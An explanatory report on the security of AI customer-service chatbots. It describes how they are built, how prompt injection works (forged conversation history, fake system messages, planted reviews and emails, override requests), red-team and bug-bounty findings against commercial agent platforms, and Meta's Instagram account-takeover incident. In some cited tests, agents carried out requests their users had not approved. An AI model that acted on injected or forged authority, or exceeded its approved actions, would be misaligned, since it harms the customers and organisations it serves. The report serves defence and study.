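# Security and assurance of customer-facing AI chatbots in critical industries

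## What is a customer-facing chatbot made of, and who controls each part?

A customer-facing chatbot is an AI assistant that talks to the public on behalf of an organisation. Banks, airlines, shops and city governments put them on their websites and in their apps to answer questions at any hour. Some chatbots, called support assistants, can also handle service requests such as looking up a customer's records or changing an account.

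Older chatbots match a customer's question to a prewritten reply and lead the customer along a fixed path, according to *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report from the US research organisation MITRE. Newer chatbots use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. They can respond to unforeseen questions, using wording that nobody has approved. The model is one of several components, which are often run by different companies.

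Three parties are involved in a customer-facing chatbot. The model provider trains the language model and sells access to it. The best-known providers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The platform vendor sells a chatbot product built on such a model, which can be anything from a cheap website plugin to a full customer-service suite. The deployer is the organisation that offers the chatbot to its own customers. A large bank that writes its own chatbot software is both vendor and deployer, but many deployers buy the software from a vendor.

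### One message, from the chat window to the bank's records

Suppose a customer uses the chat window on her bank's website to ask the bank to change the phone number on her account. Many banks send security codes to the number on file, so anyone who can change it is much closer to taking over the account.

The message starts in her browser. The chat window is typically code from the vendor that the bank has added to its own page. The bank decides where the window appears and whether a customer must log in before using it. The bank's website can confirm whose account is open only if she has logged in. Otherwise, the bank has to rely on what she says about who she is. None of the companies involved controls the browser, and a visitor with technical skill can alter anything it sends.

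The message can take one of two routes from the browser to the model provider. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, add-on programs that together ran on more than 10,000 websites. In seven of them, the website's own server sends the message directly to the model provider, using the deployer's paid account. The other ten send it to the platform vendor's server, which passes it on to the model provider and offers the deployer a dashboard for settings and logs. The study left out the enterprise suites that a bank is more likely to buy, such as Zendesk, which the researchers judged generally less prone to the flaws they were looking for. A suite is still a vendor's product, though, so this bank's messages probably go through the vendor.

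Who can see what depends largely on how the deployer connects to the model. A deployer that connects directly to the model provider can read everything the model received in the provider's request logs. The researchers had no such access for nine of the ten vendor-run plugins, and the dashboards showed too little, so they questioned their own test chatbots to work out part of what the model was receiving. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could copy text from the deployer's website into the model's input. For 13 of those, the dashboard recorded what the customer typed and what the chatbot replied, but not the copied text that had shaped the reply. Whether a bank can see more with an enterprise suite depends on the product and the contract.

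Software on the vendor's server assembles the text the model works from. A language model does not itself retain earlier messages, so some part of the system has to store the conversation and supply it again with each new message. The vendor, the deployer or the model provider can store it. In eight of the 17 plugins, the customer's browser sent back some or all of the conversation with every new message, which gives the customer control over that part of the record.

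The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the deployer or platform vendor gives the model before any conversation. Vendors often supply a template that deployers fill in. The bank's version might set the chatbot's tone, restrict it to banking, and tell it to confirm a customer's identity before changing contact details. That last instruction influences what the model writes but does not block the change if the model skips the check. The customer does not normally see the system prompt. The model provider receives it with every request but does not write it, and cannot tell from the text alone whether it matches the bank's actual procedures.

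The next part is retrieval, which fetches documents or web text and places them in the model's input so that it can answer from them. For this request, the software might find the bank's help page on updating contact details. The bank chooses which documents go into the collection, and the vendor's software searches it, often through another company's search service. The collection can include text the deployer didn't write. For example, a plugin that copies a shop's web pages also copies the customer reviews on them. Retrieval can also fail without an attacker. Stanley and Lettie note that as the collection grows, the search becomes less likely to find every relevant document, and the model may misstate the ones it does get.

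The whole bundle then goes to the model provider, which runs the model on computers it owns or rents. The provider controls how the model is trained, which requests it tends to refuse, and how long each version stays on sale. The bank and the vendor can choose among models and adjust a few settings, but they cannot inspect the training. The provider handles the full text of the request but sees nothing from the bank's database except what that text contains. It also cannot check that the woman typing is the account holder.

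This dependence can stop a chatbot from working. When Kaya and colleagues visited 200 randomly chosen websites from their list in September 2024, they found 37 with a visible chatbot that did not work. In 13 cases the deployer had used up its paid OpenAI quota, and in two the configured model had been withdrawn.

The bank's chatbot can answer a question by passing the model's reply to the customer, but to change a phone number it needs a tool, which is a function the model can call to act. The model produces a short structured request that names the tool and gives the details, here an account and a new phone number. Ordinary software on the vendor's server reads that request and carries it out, so the model does not touch the bank's records itself. Tools were already common among the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied. Chatbots could track shipments, look up orders and book appointments,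 and some plugins let deployers connect the chatbot to code on their own servers.

The vendor's server gets into the bank's systems with an access token, a stored digital credential that lets one program use another on a customer's behalf without a password. The bank issues the token and decides what it permits. Security engineers recommend least privilege, which means giving a program only the data and actions its task needs. A least-privilege token would let the chatbot change contact details only for the logged-in customer. A broader token is easier to set up, but it could let the same tool reach every account in the bank. The model provider sees the text of the tool request but normally not the token, so it cannot judge how much damage a bad request could do.

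The request finally reaches the bank's own system, which only the deployer controls. The system can accept the change, refuse it, or hold it until the customer enters a code sent to her old number. It can also check that the account named in the request matches the one logged in. The result then goes back into the model's input, and the model tells the customer that her new number is in place.

If the change turns out to be fraudulent, the bank's log will show that the chatbot's token was used to change a number at a certain minute, but the conversation is in the vendor's log. The exact text that produced the tool request, including the retrieved passages, may exist only at the vendor or the model provider, if either kept it. The bank's investigator may need both companies' cooperation to learn why the number changed.

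A deployer can also keep the model out of a request like this one. Stanley and Lettie divide a chatbot exchange into six phases, from processing the customer's input to presenting the reply. One of the early phases checks for requests that a fixed script should handle. The bank could use such a script for every change of contact details and use the model for questions about opening hours.

### Answering and acting

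A chatbot that only answers questions causes harm through people who believe its answers. In February 2024, Air Canada had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about the airline's ticket policy. A chatbot that New York City launched in October 2023 gave answers that conflicted with the city's own policies, and some of those answers could have led users to break the law. In both cases, someone had to act on an answer before it caused harm, and a sceptical reader could have checked it first.

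A chatbot with tools removes that pause. Once the bank's system has accepted the new phone number, the number has changed, however polite or accurate the accompanying message was. The person in the conversation may not be the account holder, so there may be nobody present to object. A tool that only reads data falls between these two cases, because looking up a balance changes nothing but showing it to the wrong person is a leak.

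The distinction between the two is not perfectly clear. Stanley and Lettie's ten categories of risk include "performative utterances", which are replies that make a deal or commitment the deployer never intended. A chatbot without tools can still act, in a sense, by making such a reply.

### False, manipulated or breached

Newspaper stories about a chatbot "going wrong" tend to group together failures with quite different causes. The bank's chatbot can illustrate all of them.

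The chatbot might say something false even though nobody has attacked it. It could tell the customer that her number has been updated when no tool ran, or quote a fee that the bank abolished last year. The Air Canada and New York cases are examples of this problem. The remedies are better documents, more testing, and narrower subject matter.

An attacker might manipulate a chatbot through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker can type this text into the chat (direct injection) or hide it in content the model reads, such as a review or a web page (indirect injection). Prompt injection works because models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they are processing. An attacker who got a bank's chatbot to put his phone number on a stranger's account would not have needed to break into the bank's systems, because the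 chatbot would have used its own legitimate permissions on his behalf. Security engineers call a program in that position a confused deputy.

An attacker might also breach the software around the model. If he steals the access token from the vendor's server, he can send requests to the bank without using the chatbot, so even a flawless model would not prevent the attack.

These causes can combine. The eight plugins that let the browser supply the conversation history did not check that it was genuine. Kaya and colleagues found that this ordinary software flaw made the model several times easier to manipulate. Still, the distinction affects how to read the evidence. Stanley and Lettie searched a public database of AI incidents and kept 52 of the 135 results. Their collection is a good guide to the harmful things chatbots have said, but it cannot show how often attackers bypass the model, because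 the excluded cases include those that involved only a breach of account security.

The distinction also affects what assurance a deployer should ask for. Assurance is evidence, preferably from an independent party, that a system meets stated security and safety requirements. A model provider's test results and an audit of the vendor's servers may be sound evidence about the model and the servers, but neither covers the permissions on the token that the bank issued. The assurance gap is the difference between what the available evidence shows and what the deployer needs to know about the chatbot as deployed.

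### How many organisations use them

Official statistics seldom count customer-facing chatbots separately, though Canada's come closest. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), covering the second quarter, 19.2% of businesses had used AI over the previous 12 months, and 28.2% of those had used virtual agents or chatbots. That is about one Canadian business in 20, and some of those chatbots may serve staff rather than customers.

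For the United States, there are only figures for AI use of any kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at 19.8% of businesses in early May, and at 33.9% in finance and insurance. The bureau now asks about 15 business functions, including customer service. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the same survey, reports that sales and marketing is the most common of these, and customer service is not in the top three.

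Finance has the most detailed figures, but they appear to conflict. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 73% of firms worldwide had AI-powered customer support at the pilot stage or beyond. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, 16% of respondents used AI agents for automated customer communications and 34% either used them or planned to, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

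Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The Cambridge figure counts any AI used for customer support, including systems that were fully deployed (27% of firms) and those still being piloted or developed (46%). It also includes many young financial technology companies, which were ahead of traditional institutions by 82% to 67%. The British question was about agents, meaning systems that can take steps on their own. Only 105 firms answered that part of the survey, so 16% is about 17 firms.

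British firms are also cautious about what they let agents do. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive work such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. DIGIT's examples of sensitive work don't include changing a phone number, which a bank may see as clerical but which can be a step towards a payment.

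Critical industries are sectors whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as finance, health care, energy, telecoms, transport and government services. Several of these sectors also use cheap chatbot plugins, which Kaya and colleagues found on the websites of local governments and international airports.

Many of these organisations also share suppliers. *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the Cambridge survey, reports that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, a figure that covers all uses, not just customer service. In Britain, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they classed as highly material. Shared suppliers are one source of systemic risk, the risk that one failure harms many organisations at once or interrupts a service that others depend on. A bank that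 has carefully set its own token's permissions can still lose its chatbot, or its customers' data, through a fault at a company it does not control.

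## How can a message or a web page take control of a chatbot?

The model behind the bank's chatbot receives the system prompt, the conversation and any retrieved documents as one stream of text. Software labels each part with a role. Model providers commonly use four roles: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the customer's messages, "assistant" for the chatbot's replies and "tool" for tool output.

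Providers train their models to give system messages the most authority and tool results the least, a scheme researchers call the instruction hierarchy. The training usually works, but the model processes the labels that mark each source and the text itself as one sequence, from which it predicts the next text. A sentence in a customer review that reads like an order can therefore shift that prediction, much as an order from the bank does.

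A direct injection harms the organisation or another customer whose account the attacker names. An indirect injection can harm the person using the chatbot, who may have only asked an ordinary question. If the hidden text gets into the chatbot's document collection, it can affect one customer after another until somebody removes it.

### A cure that worked for databases

Programmers have made a similar mistake with databases. Many websites look things up by sending a database commands written in a language called SQL. If a site pastes visitors' words straight into a command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. In the 2010s, these SQL injection attacks led to data breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

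SQL injection is now rare because programmers found a proper fix, the parameterised query. The site sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's words separately to fill the blank, so the database treats whatever the visitor types as data. This works because the database can use SQL's grammar to identify which part is the command, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Ordinary language has no equivalent. The same words, "Send the code to my new number", could be an instruction, a quotation or an example in a help page.

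In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers not to expect a similar cure for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, it argues that developers should think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority lies behind each request. A language model chooses whose instructions to follow by predicting from the text, so an attacker who controls some of the text can influence the choice.

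David C therefore advises organisations to plan for prompt injections that succeed. At worst, a prompt injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the chatbot's tools. He suggests that if an organisation limits those tools and still can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

He also passes on a rule from a discussion between two developers: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule is easy to apply to a bank chatbot that reads only what a logged-in customer types, since the chatbot needs no powers beyond hers. The rule becomes awkward when the chatbot also reads a web page with comments from strangers, because the chatbot should then lose the power to change her phone number.

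David C says there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper cure. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) offer a proof in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They ask how reliably any method could tell, from the numbers inside a model, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of text look inside the model, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A TV of 0.98 would mean an error rate of at least 1%. The error rate can reach zero only if there is no overlap, but there is always some at the point where text enters the model, because instructions and data use many of the same words.

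The proof has three limitations. As the model processes a word, the numbers that represent it come to reflect the surrounding text, including the role label. Pant and colleagues assume that the two kinds of text still overlap at that stage. Their result rules out only a perfect guarantee, so it is consistent with a model that fails on one attack in ten or one in ten million. It also does not cover systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool may run.

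Few people in the field now promise a complete fix for prompt injection. OpenAI has acknowledged that there may never be one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

### What 17 chatbot plugins let attackers do

The first large-scale evidence of how exposed real chatbots are comes from the plugin study by Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each plugin leaves distinctive code on any page that uses it, so the researchers searched for that code in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found 10,417 websites in the August 2024 archive, which covers 38.3 million domains. By April 2025, the same search found 17,474.

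These numbers overstate how many chatbots were working: only 125 of the 200 sites that the researchers visited had one that answered.

About 8,000 of the sites used one of the eight plugins that accepted conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it. An attacker could therefore rewrite the chatbot's side of the conversation. Seven of the eight plugins also let the attacker add fake system messages, which the model received as though the deployer had written them. The instruction hierarchy then helps the attacker, because the model is trained to give priority to messages labeled as system messages.

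Kaya and colleagues tested how much this mattered in practice by trying to extract the system prompts of 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the prompt worked on 1% of them, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. They obtained 219 prompts in total, 97% of which included an instruction to refuse questions outside the chatbot's remit.

They then built a replica of an online shop's chatbot and tested attacks on it with each of 11 models running it, all released by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in 2024 and 2025. They ran each version of an attack ten times. Forging the history made unwanted behaviour three to eight times more likely.

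A carefully written system prompt helped against some attacks. One attacker tried to get free programming work out of the shop's chatbot. On OpenAI's models, forged system messages succeeded in 98% of trials with a loosely worded system prompt, 62% with a stricter one and 24% with one that specifically banned coding. When the attacker could only type ordinary messages, each of the two stricter prompts stopped every attempt on all 11 models.

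The same stricter system prompts made no consistent difference to attacks on the chatbot's tools, and sometimes coincided with more successful ones. The replica had a tool for notifying staff when customers mentioned certain topics, and the attacker tried to use it to send the whole company a link of his choosing. Ordinary chat messages worked in every trial on Google's three models. They almost never worked on OpenAI's models, and among Anthropic's they worked mainly on the smallest, Claude 3.5 Haiku. So a deployer who tightened the prompt and saw the off-topic answers stop would still not know whether the tools were safe.

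Deployers were adding tools quickly. The most popular plugin introduced them in February 2025, and by April at least 144 of its chatbots were using them. Forty-two had custom tools that their deployers had defined. Kaya and colleagues did not test these because doing so could have changed real records, but leaked descriptions suggested that some could search databases, look up orders and recover passwords.

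The study also looked at indirect injection. All 15 plugins that copied website text took in customer reviews along with the shop's own product descriptions. Seven then gave the copied text to the model under the system label, which has the most authority. Under the instruction hierarchy, that text belongs under the tool label, which has the least.

The researchers chose 100 online shops at random from those using the most popular plugin. Without planting anything on the sites, they asked the chatbots about complaints that customers had posted. Thirty-six of the shops displayed reviews, and 13 chatbots could repeat details from them. That 13% measures exposure to attack, since nobody had attacked these shops. It is probably an underestimate, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots declined to discuss individual customers.

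Kaya and colleagues planted a malicious review on the replica, written to make the chatbot search the web for a rival brand and show the results to a customer. When the software added the review to the end of the system prompt, the attack worked in 28% to 41% of trials, depending on the other settings. When the software put the review under the tool label instead, the attack worked in 6% to 13%. More capable models were often more vulnerable when the review was in the system prompt. The attack never worked there on GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in at least 70% of trials. Kaya and colleagues think this is because the larger models are better at following instructions in the system prompt.

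A deployer would have had trouble noticing these attacks. None of the eight plugins with unchecked histories showed forged messages in its dashboard. The log displayed the chatbot's original greeting even when the attacker had deleted it from what the model received. Most dashboards also left out the retrieved text, so a deployer could not trace an odd reply back to a malicious review.

Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-history flaw to all eight vendors in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The vendor of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected websites, moved the conversation history to its own servers by December. The second-largest vendor said some customers' setups depended on modifying messages. Its plugin remained vulnerable but now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other vendors had not fixed the flaw when the study came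 out. The researchers also told the two largest vendors about the risk from reviews, and neither acted on it.

The two most popular WordPress plugins in the study each already had more than ten publicly recorded vulnerabilities of the ordinary kind. Security researchers had evidently been examining them, yet the unchecked history went unnoticed for nearly two years. The study excluded enterprise suites, and the best evidence on whether they have similar flaws comes from attacks on individual products.

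### Asking for what the policy forbids

A customer can try to get a refund he isn't owed from a support assistant by phrasing the request cleverly, without forging anything. The benchmark *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, December 2025) measures how often this works. It uses ten attack messages for each of ten kinds of customer service, including for airlines, banks and health care portals. The attacker might claim to be a manager, put the request in code, split it into innocent-looking pieces or tell the model to forget its rules.

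Five models each replied once to all 100 messages. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also judged every reply on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Zhang counted a score of 4 or 5 as a successful attack. The rates below are adjusted for differences between the scenarios and between the judges.

| Model | Successful attacks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
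| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

GPT-5 did considerably worse than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company. Deployers should not assume that a newer model is harder to manipulate.

Success rates varied even more between scenarios. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against the airline assistant and 28% against the hotel front desk. The rate was between 13% and 17% for the bank, the car dealer and the electronics shop's hotline, and between 2% and 6% for the health care portal, the housing service and the second-hand marketplace. Splitting the request into pieces was the most effective technique, with a 26% success rate, and telling the model to ignore its rules was the least effective, at 10%.

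These results are too limited to show that airlines have the worst chatbots. Each scenario's figure rests on ten messages, and the system prompts were not equally protective. The prompt for a general online store told the model not to follow encoded instructions or change roles, but the airline's prompt contained no such warning. Success was also defined broadly. A reply earned a 4 if the chatbot agreed to the request but admitted that it lacked the access to carry it out. None of the chatbots had tools, so they could not move money or change records. The benchmark measures how readily a model will agree to break policy in its first reply, which matters most if the deployer has given the model the power to carry out what it agrees to.

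### Newer models and better lies

The models in both studies are now old. Tests from 2026 suggest that their successors recognise crude attacks much better, but that a plausible story can still deceive them.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary of the inbox. Some of the emails falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, fewer than 1% of these emails got the assistant to send anything. When a second model rewrote the emails after each failure, in three separate runs of up to 15 attempts, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The best rewritten emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

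The most common trick was to include a fake earlier message in which the user said the assistant could handle such things. The assistant treated this message as permission from its own user, whereas it had treated the plain claim as an outsider's assertion. The set-up favoured the attacker in one way, because the assistant's instructions told it to send emails without asking first whenever it judged this appropriate. A deployer can choose not to give it that discretion.

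Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue from these results that the usual defence, separating instructions from data, addresses the wrong problem. An email stating that the head of department has approved a refund contains no hidden command, and whether the chatbot should act on it depends on whether she approved it. They borrow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. An attacker can succeed by lying about any of these.

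Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot to change her phone number and says a branch employee has already checked her passport, which the chatbot has no way to confirm. An honest customer and a fraudster can send the same message. If the chatbot changes the number with probability *p*, it helps the fraudster with probability *p* and turns away the honest customer with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add to 1, so at least one must be 50% or more. Training can't change that, because the information the chatbot needs isn't in its input.

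Attackers can exploit either error. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) examines planted text that makes a cautious agent refuse legitimate work. A competitor or a vandal could use such text to disable a support assistant.

The argument is sound, but the paper's title goes further than its theorem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not shown that such indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment. They also say that a trustworthy check would remove such pairs. A bank has several, such as requiring the customer to log in or sending a code to her old number. This puts it in a much better position than a general-purpose assistant working through a stranger's email. The difficulty returns when a customer has lost her old phone, which is a common reason for changing the number. The bank must then find another check or accept one of the two errors.

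Some of the failures in the paper involved no attacker. In one test, a colleague's message asked the assistant both for something it was allowed to do and for something that needed its user's approval. GPT-5.2 carried out the unapproved request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said explicitly that outside messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Deployers should therefore give a chatbot the important prohibitions in writing, as well as a list of what it may do. A model can still fail to follow written prohibitions, as GPT-5.2 did in that 12% of cases.

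Other researchers are more hopeful about training. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in an earlier defence called Meta-SecAlign, which rewarded the model for ignoring injected instructions but also kept its behaviour close to that of the original, undefended model, even on inputs that contained an attack. The new method instead trains the model to respond to a document containing an attack as the original model would have responded without it. The researchers insert the attacks themselves during training, so they have the clean document and can use the original model's response to it as the target. They also train on much stronger attacks, choosing the best of 240 attempts for each example.

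The improvement over Meta-SecAlign was large. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools, an attacker with 800 attempts at each task succeeded on 8.8% of them, down from 78.8%. This put a fairly small open model on a par with GPT-5.5, with no noticeable loss of ability on nine other tests. The result is strong evidence that training can make models more resistant to these attacks.

However, Chen and colleagues' definition of the problem leaves out much of what a public chatbot faces. They assume that the user is honest, which excludes direct injection. They also assume that the software has already marked which text the model should trust, and they exclude cases where the model should act on something it finds in the data. The bank's chatbot talks to anyone who opens the chat window, and it sometimes has to decide whether to accept what they say.

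Training against injected commands may make that kind of judgement worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested their emails on a version of Llama 3.3 trained with SecAlign. When the user had asked only for a summary and an email falsely claimed authority, the trained model sent an unauthorised reply 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the original. When asked to report suspicious emails, it flagged 55% of a set of known attacks, compared with 90% for the original. These results are for the older defence, and the newer one may perform differently.

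Filters have a similar weakness. In the same paper, two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a program that scans text for injections, had to distinguish emails that falsely claimed authority from nearly identical harmless ones. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. The filters processed only the emails, and nothing in the emails showed that the claims were false.

Another response is to have separate software, rather than the model, authorise each tool call. Pant and colleagues exempt such systems from their proof. *ContextLure* (2026) argues that knowing where text came from does not establish permission to act on it, so the permission has to come from an independent record. These designs can limit what a manipulated chatbot does, but they depend on the record being correct. *ARGUS* (2026), a defence that checks whether an agent's action follows from the evidence it has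 seen, still fails if the only evidence is a forged invoice.

The optimists and pessimists disagree less about customer service than it appears from their papers. Training can make successful attacks much rarer, but neither side has produced a model that a bank could safely trust to decide who may change the phone number on an account.

### What researchers found in working products

Enterprise platforms have also had serious flaws. Microsoft promoted Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, with a video about a customer-service agent built by the consultancy McKinsey. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how the security company Zenity built a simplified replica of that agent and attacked it. The replica acted on any email that arrived in its inbox. Zenity's first emails got it to reveal the names of its files and tools. Later emails made it send back a file of customer accounts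 and then dozens of records from a connected Salesforce database, with no employee involved.

The data came from Zenity's replica, so McKinsey was not breached. But the replica used Microsoft's actual platform, with the protections Microsoft provided. In SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025), Zenity's Tamir Ishay Sharbat explained that such agents often have filters for incoming text and for replies, but none between the model and its tools.

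Zenity reported the flaw in February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix in April and paid an $8,000 bounty. Zenity's original emails stopped working, but its tests suggested the fix was mainly a filter that recognises injections. Zenity Labs warns that an attacker can get past such a filter by rewording the message.

Later that year, another security company got a different result on the same platform. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test agent for booking holidays that had a tool for editing prices. A customer's message was enough to make the agent change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. This does not show that Microsoft's filter had failed, because the attack was new.

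*Pwn the Enterprise*, Zenity's August 2025 summary of its findings, reports that the company had located more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. It also describes an attack on Salesforce's Einstein assistant in which the attacker uses a public web form to submit a support case containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asks Einstein about open cases, it replaces the email addresses in customer records with ones the attacker controls. Although Einstein was assisting staff, anyone who could fill in the form could reach it. Salesforce said it was working on a fix, declined to give a date and closed the report.

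The most recent findings come from Intigriti, a company that runs programmes in which organisations pay researchers to report flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) presents research that earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends. Much of it concerns how support assistants identify the people they deal with.

Some assistants accepted an email's sender address as proof of identity, although senders can forge it. Even a proper check could fail if different programs read the same email differently. In one case, an attacker's email contained both the attacker's own address and a victim's. The email system verified the attacker's address, but the assistant looked up the victim's account, and the reply with the victim's data went to the attacker.

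Attackers can also forge conversation history by email. Support software often displays the quoted part of an email as an earlier message in the conversation. An attacker could write a fake quotation in which the company appeared to approve a refund, and the software would present it as a message from staff. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire show an assistant granting a $4,200 refund on this basis. They also planted a nonexistent discount code in a comment on a company's forum. The chatbot's software copied the comment into its collection, and the chatbot cited it as a company source. Kaya and colleagues had identified the same danger in shop reviews.

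Human approval did not always help. An email can contain two versions of its message, one formatted for display and one in plain text, so an employee might approve a harmless-looking request in the displayed version while the assistant follows different instructions in the plain-text one.

The bounties indicate that companies took the reports seriously. But the article does not name most of them and gives little information about which flaws they have fixed. One exception is a related attack that could make the AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser leak login codes from a user's email. Chrome's security programme marked that report "Won't Fix".

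Several of these attacks involved no manipulation of the model. One support assistant required a code, sent to the account holder's email address, before it would change a phone number, and it allowed only a few guesses. But the software counted guesses separately for each way of writing the address, so an attacker could rewrite it and get three more. At some companies, an attacker could also keep guessing by phone, because those guesses did not count toward the chatbot's limit. The model correctly required the code, so a better-trained one would have been no safer. Customers can lose their whole account when the checks around an account change are weak, as happened when Meta's support assistant handed over Instagram accounts.

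## What went wrong when Meta's support assistant handed over Instagram accounts?

In the spring of 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send password resets to their own email addresses. Meta says at most 20,225 users were affected. The strongest evidence comes from the notices Meta sent to US state attorneys general. The rest comes from the hackers' videos and press reports, which contradict Meta on several points.

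### From launch to shutdown

Meta had long offered little human help to people who lost access to their accounts. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced a test of an AI support assistant on Facebook for tasks including account recovery. On March 19, 2026, the company rolled the assistant out widely on both apps. In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) said the assistant could reset passwords on Facebook and would do so on Instagram "in the future". But the company had also begun offering the assistant, initially in selected cases in the United States and Canada, to people who could not log in to either app and so could not prove who they were by logging in.

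In the announcement, Meta said it was "rigorously testing each of these AI systems". Most of that passage was about AI for policing content, so the statement may not have covered password resets.

The misuse began on April 17, less than a month after the launch, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). It may have started earlier, since *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites messages from hackers' chat groups suggesting that the flaw was already several months old by June 1.

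Meta discovered the problem on May 31, 44 days after the date in the Maine filing. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions were spreading on the messaging app Telegram that day. Over that weekend, hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. They also claimed to have taken short usernames, which collectors prize, with a combined resale value of more than $500,000.

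404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* first reported the account takeovers on June 1, and Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that day that the company had fixed the issue. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram groups claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Android Authority reported that some developers claimed Meta had removed only the button that opened the support chat and left the software behind it accessible.

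Meta told the attorneys general that it had disabled the assistant on the day it found the misuse and cancelled all the reset links that the faulty software had produced. The public evidence does not show which version of events is correct. Some of the users who complained on June 2 may have only then noticed a theft from the weekend, and people selling stolen usernames are unreliable sources. Meta also disputes that the Obama White House account was taken over this way, though it confirms that the account was hacked, so the best-known example may belong to a different incident.

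### The missing check

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains the fault most clearly. Locked-out users could ask High Touch Support, Meta's "AI-assisted account recovery system", to email them a password reset link. The system should have compared the address a user gave with the one on the account and refused if the two differed, but it failed to do so and sent the link to the address the user gave.

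The hackers' video shows a slightly different sequence. In a press account quoted by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*), the assistant emailed a code to the new address and offered a password reset after the hacker repeated the code. This step didn't verify the hacker's identity, because repeating the code proved only that the hacker could read email sent to the address they had just supplied. The bank in the earlier example would make the same mistake if it confirmed a change of phone number by texting a code to the new number instead of the old one.

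The hackers also disguised their location to appear near the account's owner. Instagram's automated protections treat an unfamiliar location as a warning sign. In its March announcement, Meta had described an AI system that stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. An attacker who appears to be near the owner avoids the first of these signs.

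### Why 20,225 is an upper bound

Meta's count, as described in its letter to Nebraska, includes users whose password was reset through the assistant, who did not have two-factor authentication (a second proof at login, such as a code from the user's phone), and whose accounts an unauthorised person had "likely" entered. Meta calls the count an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of those logins.

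Someone who had lost her old email account, for example, could have used the fault to get back into her own Instagram account by giving the assistant a new address. Meta's records of her request might look much like its records of a theft, so even with all the logs, the company could not fully separate legitimate owners from thieves.

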